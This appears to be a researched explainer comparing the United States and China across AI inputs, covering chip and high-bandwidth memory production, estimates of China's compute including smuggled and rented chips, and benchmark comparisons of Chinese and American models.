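# How the United States and China lead in different inputs to AI, and what that means for rivalry and bargaining

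## What does it mean to lead in one AI input and not another?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), but in different parts of it. American companies design the most advanced AI chips, train the most capable models and raise far more private money than their Chinese rivals. China adds electricity supply faster, has the world's largest manufacturing industry, installs more factory robots than all other countries combined and has the larger engineering workforce. Each of these is an input, something a country needs to build or use AI.

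| Input | Leader |
|---|---|
| AI chips | United States |
| Frontier models (the most capable at a given date) | United States |
| Private capital | United States |
| Electricity | China |
| Manufacturing | China |
| Industrial robots | China |
| Engineers | China |

Most of these rankings are uncontroversial. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, ranks the United States first in top-tier models and private investment, and China first in robot installations. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) puts China ahead in electricity and describes an "electron gap" between the two countries.

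The rows for capital and engineers depend on what one counts. The capital row covers only private money. Lynch notes that Beijing channels large sums through state investment funds, so the row probably understates what China spends. The engineer row covers all engineers, not just AI specialists. Among specialists, Lynch reports that the United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, finds that about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, against 32 percent for American ones. Both can be right, because Lynch's figure covers the whole profession and CFR's covers only its top tier.

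### How the inputs combine

Compute is the calculating capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, and it requires both chips and electricity. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by processing very large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Hass, Chan and Edelman (2026) note in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, a Brookings Institution podcast discussion, that the industry now describes a data centre by the megawatts it draws rather than the number of chips it contains.

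Building an AI model takes both compute and researchers. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the American company OpenAI built GPT-3, an early text generator. The engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them. They devised an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters, then ran it for days on high-performance computers that performed quadrillions of calculations. More skilled engineers would still have needed computers to do the arithmetic, and more chips would not have replaced the engineers' decisions about which text to keep.

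Factories, robots and engineers then put models to use. Economists call this stage diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention. Kyle Chan, one of the Brookings speakers, explains that China's large manufacturing industry helps here because it makes the sensors, batteries and joints that go into robots and also has the factories that buy the robots. As the robots work, they collect data that their makers use to train the next version.

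Every stage needs money to pay for chips, power plants or researchers' salaries. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a loop in which energy powers compute, finance funds the laboratories, and the growth that AI produces adds to the pool of capital.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, points out in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that a lead in one area of AI does not necessarily bring an advantage in the others, so the United States and China could each end up ahead in different areas.

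### How to measure a lead

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed on paper by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. It measures speed in 8-bit operations (calculations on low-precision numbers) per second. For example, Epoch AI reports that the best chip from the Chinese company Huawei, the Ascend 950, delivers roughly half the performance of an H100, so 1,000 of them count as about 500 H100-equivalents.

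By this measure, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts of power, around twice New York City's average consumption. That is roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, not counting servers and cooling.

The H100-equivalent is a better unit for training than for inference, which means running a finished model. After Washington tightened its rules on chip sales in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with slow arithmetic but very fast access to memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's likely purchases at about 1.5 million H20s, which convert to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. But an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference, which depends heavily on memory. A total in H100-equivalents can therefore understate how many users China's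 chips could serve. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

A similar distinction applies to electricity. Installed capacity is the most power a country's plants could deliver at once, usually measured in gigawatts. Generation is the energy they actually deliver over a period, usually measured in terawatt-hours a year. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* gives the example of a generator with a capacity of one megawatt. Over an hour, it produces one megawatt-hour at full output and half a megawatt-hour at half output.

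A power plant's capacity factor is the ratio of its actual output to its maximum output. A one-gigawatt plant running nonstop would produce 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year (one gigawatt times 8,760 hours), but at a capacity factor of 25 percent it produces 2.19. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so a country that builds mostly solar and wind, as China now does, gets less electricity from each new gigawatt than it would from plants that can run day and night. This is one reason China's lead over the United States looks larger in capacity, which the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* puts at about two and a half times the US level, than in generation, which CFR puts at about twice.

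Each input can also be measured as a stock, which is what a country has now, or a flow, which is what it adds each year. American factories had 393,700 industrial robots at work (the stock) and installed 34,200 in 2024 (the flow), according to the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025).

A country can be ahead in its stock of an input and behind in the flow. Suppose that Country A has 100 gigawatts of power for its data centres and adds 2 gigawatts a year, while Country B has 60 gigawatts and adds 10. Today A is ahead by 40 gigawatts in stock and behind by 8 gigawatts a year in flow. If neither changes its pace, B catches up in five years, when both countries have 110 gigawatts, and then leads in both stock and flow. Until then, an official in A who says that A is ahead and an official in B who says that A is losing its lead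 are both right.

Real flows do not hold steady for five years, and chip flows can change sharply within months. Epoch AI reports that shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom supplies to Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 and reached 2 million H100-equivalents. In three months, one supplier shipped the equivalent of about an eighth of the world's stock at the start of the year. A lead in the stock of chips is a poor guide to the future unless the flow of new chips supports it.

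Which country leads can also depend on whether the measure adjusts for size. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) ranks the United States ahead of China in robot density, the number of robots per worker, but estimates that China installs about ten times as many robots a year. Anyone who says a country leads in robots therefore has to specify whether they mean total robots, robots per worker or robots installed per year.

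### From three inputs to seven

Earlier accounts of AI competition used a shorter list of inputs. CSET's 2020 paper listed data, algorithms and computing power, a division that computer scientists had long used to study machine learning. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* applied the same list to the rivalry between the United States and China. The list does not include electricity or factories as separate items.

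By July 2025, energy and manufacturing had joined the discussion. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre split the competition into five races, only one of which was to develop the most advanced models. They listed energy with computing power, data and talent as things AI laboratories need. They also warned that the United States had fallen behind China in manufacturing and that China led the world in installing industrial robots. The Council on Foreign Relations links the new attention to energy with the boom in data-centre construction, especially in the United States, which made the supply of power and skilled labour a public issue.

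Analysts still disagree about which inputs to count. The BCG Henderson Institute (2026), the research arm of a consulting firm, counts capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. Based on these inputs to the supply of AI, it finds that the United States has kept its lead. It leaves out factories and robots because they matter mainly for the use of AI. This omission affects the comparison because much of China's strength is in using AI.

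*The Mirror Scarcity*, an anonymous University of Washington essay from April 2026, argues that the United States and China are short of different things, and objects to comparisons on a single scale because they assume that both lack the same thing. In its account, the United States has chips and money but cannot connect enough power where data centres need it. In the grid region that includes Northern Virginia, the wait from a new generator's application to its commercial operation rose from under two years in 2008 to more than eight in 2025. China has power to spare but not enough advanced chips, in large part because its domestic supplier cannot produce enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor.

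The two countries face different kinds of shortage. The United States struggles to supply electricity when and where data centres need it, though companies can partly get round this by burning natural gas on site. China cannot yet make certain products at all, or cannot make enough of them, and other countries restrict their sale through export controls, which require a government licence to sell or transfer listed goods or technology abroad. Washington applies these controls to advanced AI chips, for instance, though in December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, as Kahl recounts.

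Beijing has its own controls. Michael Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race* describes the rules that China's commerce ministry announced in October 2025 on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The rules covered any product containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese heavy rare earths, wherever the manufacturer was.

Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the two countries have the same goal. American companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that could match or surpass people at intellectual work in general. He suggests that China may instead be pursuing AI in factories and other physical systems. Chan holds a similar view and expects the United States to innovate faster in software and China to innovate faster in robots, vehicles and drones. Kulacki (2025) states the idea in his title,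 *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025), a Chinese commentary published by Caixin, argues that the two countries' advantages do not overlap and leave each dependent on the other.

Not everyone accepts this. In a clip played during the introduction to the Brookings discussion, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the United States the world's AI leader and China a distant second. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), questions whether China is ahead in diffusion. Surveys of AI use contradict one another, and in one of them, 26.3 percent of working-age people in the United States use AI, compared with 15.4 percent in China. China has a solid lead in factory robots, but that does not prove it leads in the use of AI generally.

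Writers often conflate the claim that the United States and China each lack something the other has with the claim that they are pursuing different goals. If both countries want compute and the models that come from it, and each lacks a different part of what that requires, then each may have something the other could use. If they want different things, each can be ahead by its own standard, and the other's surplus is worth less to it.

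Which country is behind depends on the input and on whether one measures stock or flow. Dan Wang's *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, gives the United States an undisputed lead in models. Yet in a passage that the Lowy Institute quotes, Wang warns that China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck. A lead in an input also doesn't automatically give a government something to bargain with, because some inputs can't be traded. The United States can license chip exports to China, but China has no way to export its power grid.

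## How large is the US lead in chips and computing power?

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 25 times as much compute in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI uses Huawei as a proxy for China's progress towards making its own AI chips. China's position looks somewhat better when measured by the compute Chinese companies can use, because they also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips.

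### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also slower on average, based on each company's total compute divided by its number of chips.

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
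| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Total compute is the number of chips times the speed of each, so the gaps in number and speed multiply. If Huawei's chips were as fast as Nvidia's, Huawei would produce about a quarter of Nvidia's compute. Because its chips are slower, it produces less than 4 percent, or at most 6 percent at the high end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

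McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reached a similar figure in December 2025 from the two companies' published plans. He deliberately used generous assumptions for Huawei's production: 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's compute still came to about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve so much faster. McGuire, a fellow at CFR, argues for keeping American export controls, so he has a stake in the answer. But his production figure for 2025 matches Epoch AI's later estimate, and his figure for 2026 is well above it.

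These comparisons use the chips' rated speeds. Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice, because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese developer DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Huawei is closer to Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, which matters a great deal for inference. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best 2026 chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar.

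Counting chip designers other than Nvidia and Huawei widens the American lead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that all the AI chips Chinese companies had designed and sold amounted to about 904,000, with Huawei accounting for more than three-quarters of that total.

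### Why memory limits Huawei now

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's chip output, so more of the other inputs would add little. To make HBM, manufacturers stack memory dies (single pieces of silicon), which are then placed beside the processor and connected to it with thousands of tiny wires. A processor with slower memory spends more time waiting for data.

Epoch AI worked out where Huawei could find memory for its 1.5 million chips.

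| Memory source | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of the chips are Ascend 950PRs, which use no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. Only 16 percent of the chips use Chinese HBM.

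The foreign stockpile exists because Washington gave suppliers time to ship before its rules took effect. It announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), calculates that South Korea's Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates alone. Chinese companies had about 13 million stacks in total, and Epoch AI expects them to finish using them in 2026.

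Epoch AI therefore also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. On that basis, Nvidia's lead in 2026 is about 197 times rather than 25, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much compute.

Epoch AI expects the gap in usable HBM to shrink to 11 times by 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand and waste less of what they make. But it expects Nvidia's chips to improve too, and to have about 9 times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's. Multiplying 11 by 9 implies that Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei, which would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year. Huawei's slower processors would then hold it back nearly as much as its shortage of memory. The 9 is uncertain because it depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its 2028 chips. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, while press reports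 range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte.

### China's first mass-produced HBM3E

Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to have passed a milestone in November 2026. In late October, China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was preparing limited production of HBM3E, the type that earned most of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter (Reuters, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). Only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E chips met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at the market leader, South Korea's SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. On 25 November, Downing still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own without naming the manufacturer (*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026).

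Ten days later the investment bank Morgan Stanley reported that CXMT had begun mass production in November with a yield of about 40 percent. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), a Chinese news item on the bank's research, gives an expected yield of 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027 and puts CXMT about two years behind its foreign rivals. According to the same item, Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly began with yields of only 10 to 20 percent in 2024.

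The Japanese bank Nomura is less optimistic. It estimates a yield of about 25 percent, compared with Morgan Stanley's 40 percent, according to the Taiwanese news report *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026). Nomura counts only memory that passes final testing, so the banks may be measuring different stages of production. If the higher figure is right, CXMT gets 60 percent more memory from the same number of wafers (the discs of silicon on which manufacturers make chips) than Nomura's estimate implies. That would help China, but the gain is small compared with the 73-fold gap.

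Morgan Stanley expects China to make enough HBM3E in 2027 for about 800,000 AI chips, which would leave over 80 percent of China's AI chips without it. If each chip were as fast as an Ascend 950, which is about half as fast as an H100, they would provide around 400,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia makes more than 50 times that much computing power in 2026. The news doesn't overturn Epoch AI's forecast, because Epoch AI had already assumed that Chinese HBM would go into 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026. That number may even be too high, since mass production starts only in November.

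### Why Huawei's processors will stay slower

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology that determines how many transistors fit into a given area. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, can fit about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's, can fit about 224 million. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC compensates by printing a single layer in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre node this decade. Since TSMC will keep improving, it should still be able to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area.

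Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, reaching four times the Ascend 950's performance with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will probably increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the improvement would have to come from fitting more silicon into each package, the finished device that holds the processor dies and memory. Huawei can use larger dies or more of them, but a single defect can ruin a die, so larger ones fail more often. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of the small phone chips from a production line work, only 12 percent of dies of the largest practical size would. Huawei made its dies smaller for the Ascend 950, probably for this reason. Nvidia is also moving to larger packages, and it fills them with denser silicon.

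Huawei also links many weak chips into one system, which Epoch AI considers the company's most competitive area. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips, all of which can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does this for 384 chips, and its new SuperPoD connects 8,192. At that size, Huawei cannot give every chip a full-speed connection to every other. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. A SuperPoD should work well for models made up of many small "experts", since these mostly exchange tiny messages. For other work, it depends on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

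Linking chips also doesn't make more of them. Under McGuire's generous assumptions, Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia built almost 300,000 racks. A SuperPoD holds over 100 times as many chips as a rack, so the gap in chips is smaller, but Huawei's systems would still contain only about 4.9 million chips, compared with about 21.6 million much faster ones in Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

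For the longer term, Huawei is developing LogicFolding, a technique that stacks processor dies vertically to fit more transistors in the same area. Huawei reports that its first phone chip built this way has 54 percent higher density and uses 41 percent less power. AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger and run much hotter. The first Ascend AI chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked processors.

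### Why estimates of China's share differ

Epoch AI has published two national estimates that seem to conflict. In one, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. In the other, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate for China is higher than both, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is 14 percent of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI has more recently estimated for the whole world at the end of 2025.

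The estimates count different things. Epoch AI derived the 10 percent figure from customs records and data on Chinese production, so it covers chips located in China, whoever owns them. The 5 percent figure, also from Epoch AI, covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own, and excludes smuggled chips and those rented abroad. ChinaTalk counted everything that Chinese companies can use. Adding up ChinaTalk's components one at a time gives running totals close to each of the other figures in turn.

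| Chips counted | Running total (H100-equivalents) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese chips | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The match is only approximate, partly because the customs figure runs into 2026. Another rough check comes from a Chinese government speech, cited in a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second). If officials measured this in 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from ChinaTalk's figure of 1.82 million for chips inside China. If they used 8-bit calculations, it equals half as many.

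On any of these counts, the United States has most of the world's AI compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of it. Google alone owns about a quarter, nearly five times what Epoch AI attributes to all Chinese companies combined. Some companies mostly use compute they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies.

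### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China, and the top of the range would be most of it.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of chips diverted or missing from legitimate supply chains. About half come from a single case involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was about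 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other estimate starts with sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added chips that buyers bring in without a middleman. The median was about 700,000. Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation for both methods, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for each uncertain number, and then blended the results.

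The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, and bases its central guess of 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion. One new case can also change an estimate considerably, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 is well within Epoch AI's range, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates build on the same earlier study by the Center for a New American Security.

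Chinese companies probably get more computing power by renting it abroad than from smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would say.

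Rented chips already make up 36 percent of ChinaTalk's total. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas rental and another 7 percent from smuggling. Rental and smuggling have both come under scrutiny since Washington announced new restrictions in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), so a forecast made before then may now be too high. Rented compute is also less secure for China than chips in China, because a foreign government can order a data centre to stop serving Chinese customers.

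### Is China catching up faster than this?

The strongest argument that China could catch up faster is that it can already make far more processors than it can supply with memory. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies a month with 20,000 wafers, less than half of its advanced capacity. They calculated that Huawei could produce over 5 million Ascend 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but expected about 300,000 without foreign HBM.

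ChinaTalk's figures put an Ascend 910C at about 0.77 of an H100. If Huawei had found all the memory for 5 million of them, they would have provided 3.8 million H100-equivalents. That is over four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but only about a sixth of Nvidia's output. Much of the gap is due to Huawei's lack of memory, and the rest to its slower chips.

China has also moved quickly in DRAM, the standard computer memory from which HBM is made. CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10 percent a year later, according to 李 (2026), in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*. In September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on a new process with features as small as 11.95 nanometres. 黄 (2026), in *11.95纳米，接近全球顶尖！长鑫科技深夜披露，第五代DRAM平台实现量产*, describes the process as close to the best in the world. CXMT added that it had not yet sold the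 new products at scale and that yields would take time to improve.

Huawei will present its own HBM design at a major chip conference in February 2027. The conference accepts only designs that researchers have built and measured in silicon, but 李 cautions that a working sample does not show that Huawei can manufacture the memory in volume.

In Epoch AI's very optimistic scenario for China, Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above a published estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, a huge increase but only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's that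 year.

So China could catch up much faster than Epoch AI expects and still be far behind in 2030. Epoch AI reports that the world's production of AI compute has been growing by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. China's production has to grow at that rate just to keep its share. Software could narrow the gap in ways these estimates miss. Chinese developers are short of compute and have good reason to help Huawei improve its software, though they still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

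### How far the lead depends on other countries

American companies design the leading AI chips, but foreign companies do much of the manufacturing. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung earned 50 and 33 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 18 percent for the American company Micron, according to figures Reuters cites. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The United States would lose its current lead if these foreign companies stopped supplying Nvidia and its manufacturers, and the lead would shrink if they supplied Huawei freely.

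Before production at SMIC took off, Huawei used a shell company to buy more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Much of China's apparent progress up to 2025 therefore depended on the same foreign manufacturers that supply Nvidia.

American controls on manufacturing equipment also depend on allied governments' cooperation. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often adopted matching rules six months after Washington or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile machines. In 2025 ASML could still sell China an older lithography machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips. Most tools for stacking dies, which Huawei needs for LogicFolding, are not under export controls. China's share of sales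 at Besi, the Dutch company that leads in one type of these tools, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

South Korea's memory makers now also depend on China for some technology. Samsung and SK Hynix recently licensed a wafer-bonding method from China's YMTC to make denser storage chips. Beijing has drafted export controls on that method, according to South Korean press reports that 林 cites.

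## How large is the US lead in models and money?

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about three to eight months, depending on the test. The gap in money is much larger. American AI companies raised 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much from AI as China's six leading AI firms.

Most measures of the model gap compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only as a service. These measures also roughly compare the two countries, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

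*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses a similar index, while its *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) covers only cybersecurity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five subjects. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (CIW, 2026), a summary of Stanford's AI Index, reports scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

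| Source | What it compares | Date (2026) | Chinese gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | December | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | January to May | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | October | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | Five subjects, from hacking to mathematics | May | 8 months |
| CIW | Users' votes on Arena | March | 2.7% |

### What the gaps measure

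To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. An estimate made just after a Chinese release will therefore look better for China than one made a month later.

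The initial lag also depends on which release date is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that customers could use Kimi through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, and counting from that day cuts the lag to 52 days. Kimi then scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests in that index between versions, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable.

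The 2.7 percent gap on Arena is harder to interpret. The top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 and the top Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Arena uses a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing how often voters are predicted to prefer each model. A 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. People who ask everyday questions can barely tell the two apart, but this is weak evidence of how the models handle difficult work.

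CAISI adapts a statistical method used for school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts ability into points, with each additional 400 points multiplying the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

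### Why the estimates disagree

The gap depends heavily on the tasks, as some of CAISI's results for the two models show.

| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 32% |
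| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 44% |

On tests that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its tests in advance, found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Developers can fit a model to public tests, deliberately or by accident, when the questions end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

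Fitting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The hacking test is public, yet it produced the widest gap in the table. The mathematics test is so easy for both models that it cannot show which is better. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* divides the history of AI into eras with different benchmarks because a fixed set of tests eventually stops separating the best models.

Later Chinese models did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from six months earlier in general ability and one from four months earlier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the hacking gap for leading open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.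 The gap in general ability has not narrowed in the same way. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

All these comparisons can miss models that American companies have built but not released. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. CAISI later tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 41 percent and GLM-5.2 21 percent. Without Mythos Preview, the American lead on this test would be 19 points instead of 36.

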